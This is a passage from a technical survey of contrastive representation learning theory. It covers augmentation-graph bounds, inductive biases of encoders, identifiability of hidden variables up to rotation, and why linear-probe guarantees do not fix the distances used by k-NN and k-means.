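If the data come from $m$ separate distributions, then in the limit of small $\sigma$, $\rho_{m+1}$ is at least a constant factor times $\sigma$ times the smallest Cheeger constant among them. The Cheeger constant of a distribution is the smallest ratio, over all ways of cutting it in two, of the probability density integrated along the cut to the mass of the lighter side. A dumbbell with a thin handle has a small Cheeger constant because it can be cut through the handle. The Cheeger constant of a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction does not shrink as the dimension grows.

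Their main example distorts such clusters with an unknown function. A point $z$ is drawn from one of $r$ Gaussians in $d'$ dimensions, each with covariance $I/d'$, and the function maps it to an input in $d$ dimensions. The function may stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $\kappa$. The centres of the Gaussians must be at least of order $\kappa\sqrt{\log d}/\sqrt{d'}$ apart.

With $d=d'=10{,}000$ and $\kappa=1$, that separation is about 0.03 times a constant, while two random points from the same Gaussian are about 1.4 apart. Distances between individual points therefore reveal very little about the clusters, and HaoChen and colleagues note that distance-based clustering does not apply. Even so, they prove that the best linear probe has an error of at most about

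$$\frac{\kappa^2}{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)},$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ is a power of $d$. The error can be small even if the noise is much weaker than the variation in the data, since many small steps can connect a whole cluster. Gaussian noise is a far simpler augmentation than cropping, however, and the example assumes that each cluster fills its region without gaps.

### How the loss performed in 2021

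HaoChen and colleagues trained ResNet encoders with the spectral loss and compared them with encoders trained by two methods of the time, SimCLR and SimSiam. After 800 passes through the training data, linear probes had these accuracies, in per cent.

| Pretraining method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.60 | 63.88 | 48.12 |
| SimSiam | 91.40 | 65.87 | 46.76 |
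| Spectral contrastive loss | 92.07 | 66.18 | 49.86 |

After 100 passes over the full ImageNet dataset, the spectral loss reached 66.97% accuracy, while the four methods it was compared with scored between 66.5% and 68.1%. It did not need very large batches or the techniques that some of the other methods use to keep all embeddings from becoming equal.

These results show that the loss was practical, but they test the theorem only loosely. During training, the encoder had extra layers at the end and a final step that scaled its output vector to a fixed length, whereas the linear probe used an earlier layer. After 200 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 28.8% to 41.3% depending on the chosen length, while SimCLR reached 43.3%.

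### The same eigenvectors in other methods

Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, extended the spectral account to InfoNCE and to a logistic contrastive loss. They treat the exponential in these losses as part of the similarity score. With unlimited flexibility, all three losses then have the same ideal score,

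$$K(x,x')=\frac{w_{xx'}}{w_xw_{x'}},$$

except that InfoNCE fixes it only up to a constant factor within each connected part of the graph. This is the probability ratio that already appeared in the work of van den Oord and colleagues and of Tosh and colleagues.

The classes separate in the leading eigenvectors, but not in the ideal scores alone. In the six-crop example, $K$ is 1.44 for a dog's head and trunk, but it is higher for a dog's head and a cat's head (0.12) than for a dog's head and tail (0). The spectral loss finds the leading eigenvectors directly when $k$ is small. For the other losses, Johnson and colleagues use kernel principal component analysis after training to extract them. This method finds the directions of greatest variance from similarity scores alone. Their linear guarantee covers the extracted coordinates and may not hold for a standard SimCLR embedding.

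They also prove that, among all $k$-dimensional representations, the top $k$ eigenvectors (rescaled by $1/\sqrt{w_x}$) give the smallest worst-case squared error for linear prediction when all we know about the target function $g$ is that $\mathbb E[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2]\le\varepsilon$. That error is at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma_{k+1}))$.

To check whether trained networks find these eigenvectors, Johnson and colleagues built two artificial tasks for which they could compute $K$ exactly. One used overlapping rectangles on a grid and the other used handwritten digits reduced to a random sample of pixels. Several losses and network designs recovered the eigenvectors well after tuning. Forcing all embeddings to the same length, or reducing the output dimension, generally made recovery worse. Weaker augmentation, which leaves many eigenvalues close to 1 and hard to tell apart, had the same effect.

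Methods without negative samples fit the same picture, according to Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*. One such method, VICReg, has a loss with three parts: it pulls positive pairs together, keeps the variance of each coordinate from falling too low, and discourages correlations between coordinates. Let $G_{ij}=1$ if training inputs $i$ and $j$ form a positive pair and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ contain the embeddings $z_i$ as rows. The first part is proportional to

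$$\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\|z_i-z_j\|^2=2\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(Z^\top(D-G)Z\right),$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums of $G$. If the other two parts are exactly zero, minimising this expression is the same problem as Laplacian eigenmaps, a method from 2003 that embeds a graph using its smoothest eigenvectors. Balestriero and LeCun link Barlow Twins, another method without negatives, to a nonlinear form of canonical correlation analysis. They link SimCLR to ISOMAP, which tries to preserve distances along a curved surface, but their exact solution applies to a version of SimCLR with a different similarity function and a squared-error loss.

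Balestriero and LeCun prove that a linear probe can fit the labels perfectly if and only if the label vectors lie in the span of the eigenvectors of $G$ with nonzero eigenvalues. This condition concerns the training set, where each photograph normally forms a separate cluster. With a million photographs and a few thousand dimensions, many embeddings therefore minimise the VICReg loss equally well, and $G$ provides no basis for choosing one that matches the labels. They also recommend VICReg over the other two methods when positive pairs fit the task poorly, because it can preserve more independent directions. That advice is based on how well a probe can fit the training labels, and more directions always make fitting easier.

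*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) starts from a chosen encoder and derives augmentations that would lead to it. VICReg and the spectral loss can both reach that encoder with the same augmentations. The augmentations needed to reach the same encoder differ considerably between network architectures.

### Do real augmentations overlap?

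All the guarantees from the graph depend on edges between different photographs, which exist only where two photographs can produce the same augmented image, pixel for pixel. HaoChen and colleagues reply that the graph covers every photograph that could exist, so it is sparse but not empty. Such edges are plausible with Gaussian noise, which can in principle turn any image into any other. They are much less clearly present with a crop and colour shift, and nobody can inspect the full graph to check.

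If photographs share no augmentations, each one is its own cluster. The theorem then requires more than twice as many dimensions as there are photographs in the population, and for any realistic $k$ the conductance in the bound is zero. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that real augmentations are close to this extreme, and that no guarantee can then work unless it accounts for the network architecture.

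One response is that strong augmentation creates more overlap than one might expect, since heavy cropping and colour distortion remove much of what makes a photograph unique. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) tested this idea on synthetic data by varying the strength of augmentation. Contrastive learning reached 100% test accuracy when the augmentations connected examples within each class but not examples from different classes. The paper acknowledges that these conditions cannot hold exactly on real data. Its successor, *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, proposes a label-free score for learned representations that agreed well with downstream performance. This supports using overlap to choose augmentations, but it does not show that the exact overlaps assumed in the theorem exist.

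The network may make up for missing edges. A convolutional network tends to give similar embeddings to crops that look alike, even if no photograph could produce both. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) compared three architectures on CIFAR-10 with different sets of augmentations. A convolutional ResNet-18 had higher linear-probe accuracy than a vision transformer under every set, and the transformer did better than a fully connected network, which treats an image as an unordered list of numbers. Architecture mattered most when the augmentations were not diverse enough. The fully connected network gained almost nothing from augmentations other than cropping. In HaoChen and colleagues' theorem, the architecture affects the bound only through its complexity and its ability to represent the ideal encoder, so the bound cannot explain these differences.

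## What a low pretraining loss leaves undetermined

Two encoders can have the same contrastive loss even though only one is useful for classification. Suppose the data consist of four equally likely photographs, two of dogs and two of cats, and no two photographs can produce the same augmented image. An encoder maps every augmentation of a photograph to a single point, using the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. A straight line separates the dogs from the cats if the dogs are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but not if they are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the inner products within positive pairs and between random inputs, and swapping two photographs doesn't change the distribution of either. If all four points are moved out to a distance of $\sqrt2$ from the origin, both encoders have a spectral loss of $-2$, the lowest any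 two-dimensional encoder can reach.

### Shuffling the inputs

Saunshi and colleagues turn this into a general argument in their 2022 paper on inductive biases (the preferences built into an architecture or a training method). They assume $N$ equally likely inputs, half with each label, whose augmentations never overlap. They also assume that the random transformations are drawn from the same distribution for every input, as when a program chooses a crop position and a colour shift regardless of the image.

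Take any encoder $f^*$ and shuffle the inputs at random. The new encoder gives each augmentation of a photograph the embedding that $f^*$ gives to the same augmentation of the photograph's substitute. This is possible because every augmented image identifies its original. The loss stays exactly the same, but the labels are now scattered at random over the embeddings. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions can label $N$ points in at most about $N^d$ ways, out of nearly $2^N$ ways to give half the points each label. After most shuffles, therefore, no linear classifier does much better than guessing:

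$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac12-O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

For a billion photographs and 512 dimensions, the square root is about 0.003.

If a bound on the classification error uses only the data, the augmentations, the number of dimensions and the value of the loss, it must also hold for the shuffled encoder. It therefore has to allow an error of almost one half. A useful bound needs either overlapping augmentations or some information about the encoder beyond its loss.

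A little overlap is not enough to rescue the bound of HaoChen and colleagues. Suppose that some classifier can identify the original input from one augmentation with error at most $\tau$. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues $\gamma_i$ of the augmentation graph then satisfy

$$1-\gamma_{d+1}\le\frac{2\tau}{1-d/N}.$$

The estimate of $\tau$ comes from a ResNet-18 trained to recognise which of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in a class had produced an augmented image. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new augmentations. With $\tau=0.005$ and $d$ much smaller than $N$, the eigenvalue gap is at most about 0.01. The bound divides the excess pretraining loss by the square of this gap, which multiplies the excess by at least about 10,000.

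The experiment only distinguishes 5,000 images, but the graph in the theorem includes every possible photograph. Telling a photograph from all its possible near-duplicates would be harder, so the true overlap could be larger than the experiment suggests.

### The hypercube example

Saunshi and colleagues also built an example in which contrastive learning works for one kind of encoder and can fail for another. An input is a list of $D$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a linear rule on the first $k$ values gives the label. An augmentation draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiplies the other $D-k$ values by it. This changes only values that don't affect the label, as a good augmentation should, but it preserves their signs, so each augmented input still identifies its original.

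The problem arises even when inputs have only two coordinates, the label $x_1$ and a coordinate $x_2$ that the augmentation shrinks. Compare the encoders $f(x)=x_1$ and $g(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_2)$. Both give the same value to all augmentations of an input, and both output $+1$ for half the inputs and $-1$ for the rest. Both therefore have a spectral loss of $-1$, although $g$ contains no information about the label.

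A linear encoder cannot compute a sign. If it uses only $x_2$, the shrinking makes the two members of a positive pair differ, and its lowest loss is $-0.5625$, reached at $1.5\,x_2$. The best one-dimensional linear encoder therefore uses $x_1$.

Saunshi and colleagues trained encoders on the full example, with these results.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand to be useful | 4.939 | 100 |
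| Constructed by hand to be useless | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and the best accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points while hardly changing its loss, so accuracy depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

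For encoders that are linear in some fixed features, Saunshi and colleagues prove a bound that takes this restriction into account. It uses the share of each feature's variance that disappears when one averages over the augmentations of an input, rather than the eigenvalues of the augmentation graph. In the hypercube example, this share is zero for the first $k$ coordinates and a quarter for the others, whose variance falls from $1/3$ to $1/4$. That gap is large enough to give a useful guarantee when the label is the first coordinate, because the classification error is then at most $32k$ times the amount by which the spectral loss exceeds the lowest value a linear encoder can reach. These shares are easy to compute from unlabelled data, but the theorem does not extend to deep networks, whose features change during training.

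### Architectures on images and text

On CIFAR-10, Saunshi and colleagues compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which alternately mixes information across image patches and across channels. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations, the relation between loss and accuracy was similar for all three, but it differed between them when random crops were removed.

In the clearest test, each image received a few pseudorandom pixels that identified it, so augmentations of different images could never overlap. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their classification accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not rely on the added pixels and still classified well. These losses were measured on unseen data, so overfitting to the training images does not explain the difference.

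Ordinary augmentations are not enough to make the architecture unimportant. Saunshi and colleagues also obtained a ResNet with low loss and poor accuracy under the full SimCLR augmentations, using an adversarial change to the training procedure and a small change to the network. This shows that such encoders exist, even if normal training does not find them.

The text experiments used AG News articles. A bag-of-words encoder, which averages one learned vector per word, reached about 90% accuracy with all four augmentation schemes, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss than the other encoders. A transformer failed when the augmentation dropped 30% of the words, and shuffling the remaining words helped only partly.

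When each augmentation was either the first or the second half of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed. Adding the full article as a third option made both work well. Overlap does not easily explain this improvement, because including the full article makes two articles less likely to produce the same augmentation.

### Encoders that can express only some clusters

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, responded by adding the encoder class to the augmentation-graph theory. Even if the graph has a vast number of disconnected pieces, encoders in that class may be unable to separate most of them.

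Their theorem divides the augmented inputs into $m$ clusters, each with a single label. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of positive pairs may cross from one cluster to another, and some available encoder must be able to output which cluster an input belongs to. The new condition concerns functions $g$ that are linear in the output of an available encoder. Within every cluster, each such function must satisfy

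$$\frac{\mathbb E\left[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\right]}{\mathbb E\left[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\right]}\;\ge\;\beta,$$

where $x'$ is an independent draw from the same cluster. The ratio is zero if $g$ splits the cluster into two groups without separating any positive pair. The condition therefore allows a cluster to consist of disconnected pieces, provided that no available encoder can tell them apart.

With an embedding of exactly $m$ dimensions, the squared error of the best linear predictor of the label is then at most

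$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha},$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and smallest clusters. For ten equal clusters with $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.01.

HaoChen and Ma also prove a version that uses eigenfunctions, the counterpart of eigenvectors for infinite graphs, and can require far fewer dimensions. In one example, the inputs lie on a hypercube with 100 coordinates, the augmentation leaves ten of them unchanged, and the label is one of those ten. A linear encoder needs only ten dimensions to predict the label perfectly. If the encoder can be any function, then for every number of dimensions up to $2^{99}$, some encoder with minimal loss is useless for predicting the label.

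Convolution helps in a similar way when the informative part of the input can appear anywhere. If a patch of five values in an input of 1,000 determines the label, a one-layer convolutional network needs 32 outputs. A fully connected network of the same depth with fewer than 16,000 outputs can reach minimal loss and still fail.

To see whether real networks meet the conditions, HaoChen and Ma trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 to produce $m$ uncorrelated coordinates that change as little as possible within a positive pair. They scaled the embeddings to an average squared length of one, then measured the average squared distance between the two members of a pair.

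| Coordinates ($m$) | Vision transformer | Wide ResNet | ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.168 | 0.138 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| 300 | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.459 | 0.521 |

All four could separate about ten groups well and 300 groups only poorly, as the theory requires. But each number is only the best value that training found. A high value at $m=300$ could mean that the network cannot express a good division into 300 groups, or that the optimiser missed one. HaoChen and Ma have no practical way to measure $\beta$. Their theorem also requires the embedding dimension to equal $m$, because extra dimensions can fill up with the wrong features. They leave larger embeddings as an open problem.

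### Internal discrepancy

*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* takes a different approach and puts what the loss leaves out into the bound as a separate term. In the proof of Arora and colleagues, the average embedding of the positive partners of $x$ equals the class mean, because the two members of a pair are independent given the class. Without independence, that average depends on $x$. The internal discrepancy measures how far it is from the mean $\mu_{c(x)}$ of the class of $x$:

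$$\mathrm{Disc}(f)=\mathbb E_x\left\|\,\mathbb E\left[f(x^+)\mid x\right]-\mu_{c(x)}\right\|.$$

If moving the embedding of $x^+$ by one unit changes the loss by at most $\eta$, then replacing the average partner with the class mean costs at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Disc}(f)$. The rest of the proof uses Jensen's inequality as before, and the result is

$$L_{\text{sup}}(f)\;\le\;L_{\text{con}}(f)+\eta\,\mathrm{Disc}(f).$$

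Here $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss and $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the loss of the mean classifier when it must pick the right class from a random sample of classes. For InfoNCE with embeddings of length 1 and temperature 1, $\eta$ is 1.

In the example with four photographs, the discrepancy is 0.71 when the dogs are at neighbouring points and 1 when they are opposite each other. In the second case both class means are at the origin, so the mean classifier can only guess. The paper proves that the extra term cannot be dropped, using an encoder whose contrastive loss is almost minimal but whose class means are all zero. As the number of negatives grows, the gap between this encoder's two losses approaches $\eta\,\mathrm{Disc}(f)$.

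Earlier assumptions can be used to bound the discrepancy. It is zero under the independence assumption of Arora and colleagues, and at most $r+r/\sqrt\beta$ under HaoChen and Ma's condition, where $r$ is the root-mean-square distance between the embeddings of a positive pair. With $r=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is about 0.42.

Calculating the discrepancy requires class labels. Anyone who has those labels can also train a linear probe and measure its error directly, so the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a test. For use during pretraining, the paper offers a label-free substitute called the relaxed k-means loss,

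$$\sum_{i,j}\min\left\{\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|,\;t\right\},$$

which pulls together embeddings that are already closer than a threshold $t$. Despite its name, it doesn't involve running k-means. Adding it to InfoNCE improved linear probes, most clearly on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

The theoretical link between this loss and the spread of the classes is weaker than it looks. For ten equal classes whose embeddings are at least $t$ apart, pairs from different classes contribute $0.9\,t$ times the number of pairs. For embeddings no longer than $R$, the paper's basic inequality then allows an average distance from the class mean of up to $18R$, although that average can never exceed $R$. A sharper version subtracts the contribution of pairs from different classes, but calculating it requires the class sizes.

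### Recovering hidden variables up to a rotation

Under stronger assumptions about the data, a minimal loss does determine the embedding almost completely. Suppose each input is $x=g(z)$, where $z$ is a vector of hidden variables, such as an object's position and lighting, and $g$ is an unknown function that loses no information. The embedding is then a function of the hidden variables, $h(z)=f(g(z))$, and the question is how $h(z)$ relates to $z$.

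In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assume that $z$ is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. Its positive partner $\tilde z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the sphere, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top\tilde z}$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the partners more alike. The embedding has as many dimensions as $z$, and every embedding has length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, where $\tau$ is again the InfoNCE temperature.

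The proof has three steps. With infinitely many negatives, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of $\tilde z$ and a model distribution proportional to $e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, which requires

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\,z^\top\tilde z\qquad\text{for all }z,\tilde z.$$

Finally, a map that preserves inner products in this way must be linear. To see why, let $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Their images are also perpendicular and all have the same length, so they can serve as axes for the embedding space. Along these axes, $h(z)$ has the same coordinates as $z$, up to the common scale. So $h(z)=\sqrt{\tau\kappa}\,Az$, where $A$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. (From here on, "rotation" includes reflections.)

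Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten hidden variables and a random neural network as $g$. They predicted the hidden variables from the embeddings by linear regression and measured the share of variance explained, $R^2$. $R^2$ was 99.4% when the data met the assumptions, and between 98.1% and 99.9% in eleven settings that violated them. Regression on the raw inputs explained only 62% to 68%. Recovery broke down when the distribution of $z$ was more concentrated than the distribution of positive partners, because positive pairs then looked no more alike than random ones.

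Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that one cannot check the assumption about positive pairs without knowing the true hidden variables, which nobody knows for real photographs.

### When only a linear map is certain

Many models use two separate encoders. A language model, for example, scores a text $x$ and a possible next word $y$ by $f(x)^\top g(y)$, where $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the word (this $g$ is unrelated to the function that generates the data). Multiplying the first coordinate of $f$ by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of $g$ by 10 leaves every score the same. More generally, replacing $f$ by $Af$ and $g$ by $(A^{-1})^\top g$ also preserves every score, for any invertible matrix $A$.

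Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that nothing else can vary. Suppose two trained models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, give the same probabilities. The ratio of the probabilities of two candidates $y_a$ and $y_b$ must then agree, and taking logarithms removes the normalising constants:

$$\left(g'(y_a)-g'(y_b)\right)^\top f'(x)=\left(g(y_a)-g(y_b)\right)^\top f(x).$$

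For an embedding of $d$ dimensions, $d$ suitable pairs of candidates give $d$ linear equations, whose solution is $f'(x)=Af(x)$ with the same $A$ for every $x$. This requires at least $d+1$ candidates. A language model has tens of thousands of candidate words, but a classifier with ten classes meets the requirement only if its embedding has at most nine dimensions. The theorem covers BERT and GPT models as well as the contrastive predictive coding of van den Oord and colleagues.

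If the same encoder produces both vectors in the loss, as in SimCLR, the same matrix $A$ multiplies both. The scores then stay the same only if $A^\top A$ is the identity, which makes $A$ a rotation.

Roeder and colleagues compare two trained models, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues compare a trained model with the true hidden variables. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) emphasises this difference, since two models' representations can differ only by a linear map even when neither matches those variables. Nelson and colleagues add that whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, reduces the linear map between two models to a rotation.

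### Positive pairs that always share something

The von Mises–Fisher assumption implies that every hidden variable can change within a positive pair. Real augmentations rarely have this property, since cropping a photograph of a dog does not turn it into one of a cat. *The Loss Is Not Enough* calls this property the diversity condition. It requires that, from almost every starting point, positive partners can reach every region of the hidden space that has positive probability.

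When the condition fails, the loss can favour a distorted embedding. Let $z=(u,v)$, and suppose that positive partners always share $u$ and differ only in $v$. The paper studies the map

$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\|(u,\lambda v)\|}$$

and proves that for $\lambda$ slightly below 1 it has a lower loss than any rotation. Take the partners $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$, which share the first coordinate. Their inner product is 0.36, and with $\lambda=0.9$ it rises to 0.41. Shrinking $v$ a little therefore brings positive pairs closer at once. The cost, a less even spread of embeddings over the sphere, is much smaller for small changes.

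The paper tested this on a sphere in three dimensions, using five functions to generate the inputs. The numbers are $R^2$ values from linear regression.

| Generating function | Diversity holds | First coordinate fixed | Fixed, with corrected loss | Fixed, with an encoder built to invert the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
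| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Patchwise rotations | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The drop in the second column is far larger than the slight distortion in the proof. One likely reason is that points with different first coordinates never form a positive pair. A flexible encoder can therefore rearrange the groups, much as in the shuffling argument.

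The corrected loss draws its negatives only from points that share $u$ with the positive pair. Every rotation minimises this loss, but other maps do too, which is consistent with the partial recovery in the table. The last column shows that the right architecture can make up for missing diversity, but the designers of those encoders knew the generating function, which is unknown for photographs.

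Failing to recover $z$ does not always harm classification. If the label depends only on $u$, shrinking $v$ removes irrelevant variation. The useful encoder in the hypercube example goes further and discards everything that the augmentation changes.

### Removing the rotation

A contrastive loss that depends only on inner products does not change when all embeddings are rotated by the same $R$, because $(Rz)^\top(Rz')=z^\top z'$ for every rotation $R$. Individual coordinates of the embedding therefore have no particular meaning.

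One remedy is to measure similarity with a distance that rotations change. Rotating $(1,0)$ by 45 degrees, for instance, raises the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates from 1 to about 1.41. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a loss based on such a distance recovers each hidden variable separately, up to order, sign and scale, if the true distribution of positive pairs is based on the same distance. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) notes that recovering the variables separately is impossible when the distribution resembles a Gaussian, which looks the same after a rotation. *InfoNCE* (2024) proves that when some variables change more than others within a pair, a modified loss leaves only rotations among variables that change equally undetermined.

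*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* instead changes the encoder by ending it with a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so every coordinate of the embedding is at least zero. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ satisfy this constraint, but rotating them by 45 degrees makes one of their coordinates negative.

The theorem assumes $m$ latent classes, with the two members of a positive pair independent given the class, and an embedding of $m$ dimensions. An encoder that minimises the spectral loss under the constraint then has the coordinates

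$$f_c(x)=\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}},$$

one for each latent class $c$. For two equally common classes, an input that belongs to the first with probability 0.8 has the embedding $(1.13,\,0.28)$.

This solution is unique, apart from the order of the coordinates, if every class has at least one input that belongs to no other class. The embeddings of these $m$ inputs, one per class, are perpendicular in every solution. Two non-negative vectors can be perpendicular only if no coordinate is positive in both. With $m$ such vectors and $m$ coordinates, each vector must lie along its own axis.

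In 2024 experiments with SimCLR, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for a typical input. Linear probe accuracy rose slightly, from 68.7% to 69.4% on ImageNet-100 and from 58.6% to 59.7% on CIFAR-100. Image retrieval on ImageNet-100 using the network's final layer improved from 10.9 to 14.2 (mean average precision over the top ten results), and stayed at 14.2 when only the 512 most active of the 2,048 coordinates were kept. Removing the rotation cannot explain the better retrieval, because a rotation does not change which images are closest. The constraint must have changed the arrangement of the embeddings in some other way.

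### Rotations and other linear maps

For any matrix $A$, the squared distance between two embeddings after the map is

$$\|Az-Az'\|^2=(z-z')^\top A^\top A\,(z-z').$$

If $A$ is a rotation, $A^\top A$ is the identity and every distance stays the same. A general invertible matrix can change which points are close. The point $(1,0)$ is nearer to the origin than $(0,2)$, but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 puts them at distances 10 and 2. A linear regression can undo either kind of map, so even an $R^2$ of 100% does not show that the embedding preserves the distances between the hidden variables.

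## Why a linear guarantee does not fix distances

The guarantees for linear probes bound the error of the best probe, and embeddings with very different distances can have the same best error. HaoChen and colleagues prove this as a lemma because their theorem relies on it. The encoder that minimises the spectral loss is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{P(x)}}\,R\,\mathrm{diag}\left(\sqrt{\gamma_1},\dots,\sqrt{\gamma_k}\right)v(x).$$

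Here $v(x)$ lists the values of the top $k$ eigenvectors at $x$, $P(x)$ is the probability that a random augmentation gives $x$, and $R$ is some rotation. The lemma allows HaoChen and colleagues to ignore everything in front of $v(x)$, which loses nothing for a linear probe. The rotation also preserves distances, but the rest of what they ignore can change them.

### What a linear probe can undo

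Let $z_x$ be the embedding of input $x$, and let $z'_x=s_xQz_x$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix shared by all inputs and $s_x$ is a positive number that can differ for each input. The best linear probe has the same error on $z'_x$ as on $z_x$, by the lemma.

To prove it, take any probe with weight vectors $w_c$ and give the new embeddings the weights $w'_c=(Q^{-1})^\top w_c$. The new score for class $c$ is

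$$w_c'^\top z'_x=s_x\,w_c^\top Q^{-1}Q\,z_x=s_x\,w_c^\top z_x.$$

All the scores for $x$ grow or shrink by the same positive factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Every probe on the old embeddings therefore has a counterpart on the new ones with identical predictions. The same argument with $Q^{-1}$ works in the other direction.

The lemma concerns probes without offsets. A probe with offsets can also undo a shift of all the embeddings, but it cannot always undo rescaling each embedding by a different factor. For example, a threshold at 1.5 separates points at 1 and 2 on a line, but rescaling both to length one makes them coincide. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove a matching result for boundaries with offsets. They count the minimum number of points from other classes that fall on the target side of a flat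 boundary when the whole target class is on that side. This count stays the same under any one-to-one affine map.

Far fewer linear maps leave the results of k-NN and k-means unchanged. Suppose a matrix $A$ stretches some directions more than others. Then there are perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ whose images are also perpendicular, with $Au$ shorter than $Av$. Put a query at the origin, one labelled example at $1.01u$ and another at $v$. The example at $v$ is nearer before the map, but the other is nearer afterwards if $Av$ is more than 1% longer than $Au$. (For a smaller difference, replace 1.01 by a number closer to 1.) The corners of a rectangle with sides $1.01u$ and $v$ give the same reversal for k-means with two groups. Therefore, only rotations and reflections, with or without a common rescaling, preserve the results for every data set. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network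 Models* (2023) notes that a common rescaling multiplies all distances by the same factor and leaves angles unchanged.

| Rule | Shift | Rotation, reflection or common rescaling | Any other invertible matrix | Separate positive factor for each point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe with offsets | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Best linear probe without offsets | Can change | Same | Same | Same |
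| Nearest centroid | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| k-NN, Euclidean distance | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| k-NN, cosine similarity | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |
| k-means | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |

### An example with four points

Suppose class A has points at $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$, and class B has points at $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,5)$. The sign of the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. But each point is 2 away from a point of the other class and 5 away from the other point in its own class. If each point in turn takes the label of its nearest neighbour among the other three, all four labels are wrong.

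K-means with two groups also fails to recover the classes. Grouping the points by class puts each one 2.5 from its centre, so the sum of squared distances, which k-means minimises, is $4\times6.25=25$. Grouping them by their second coordinate puts each one only 1 from its centre, which gives a sum of 4.

Now divide the second coordinate by 5. The same probe still works, and both distance-based methods become right.

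| | Original embedding | Second coordinate divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the best linear probe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Errors of the nearest-neighbour rule | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| k-means cost of grouping by class | 25 | 1 |
| k-means cost of grouping by second coordinate | 4 | 4 |

Whether the original distances are useful depends on the task. If the task were to separate the points by their second coordinate, every rule would work well on the original embedding, but k-NN and k-means would perform poorly on the rescaled one. A linear probe can handle both tasks with either embedding.

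Whitening the embeddings does not solve the problem. Here it turns the rectangle into a square, so every point is as far from its partner as from a point of the other class, and the two ways of grouping have the same k-means objective value. Whitening selects one of many possible sets of distances without using the labels.

The nearest-centroid classifier is right in both columns because the class means differ only in the first coordinate, but other matrices can make it fail. Adding each point's first coordinate to its second moves class A to $(1,1)$ and $(1,6)$ and class B to $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,4)$. The squared distance from $(1,1)$ is then 6.25 to its own class mean and 4.25 to the other. The same distances hold for $(-1,4)$, so the classifier mislabels two of the four points.

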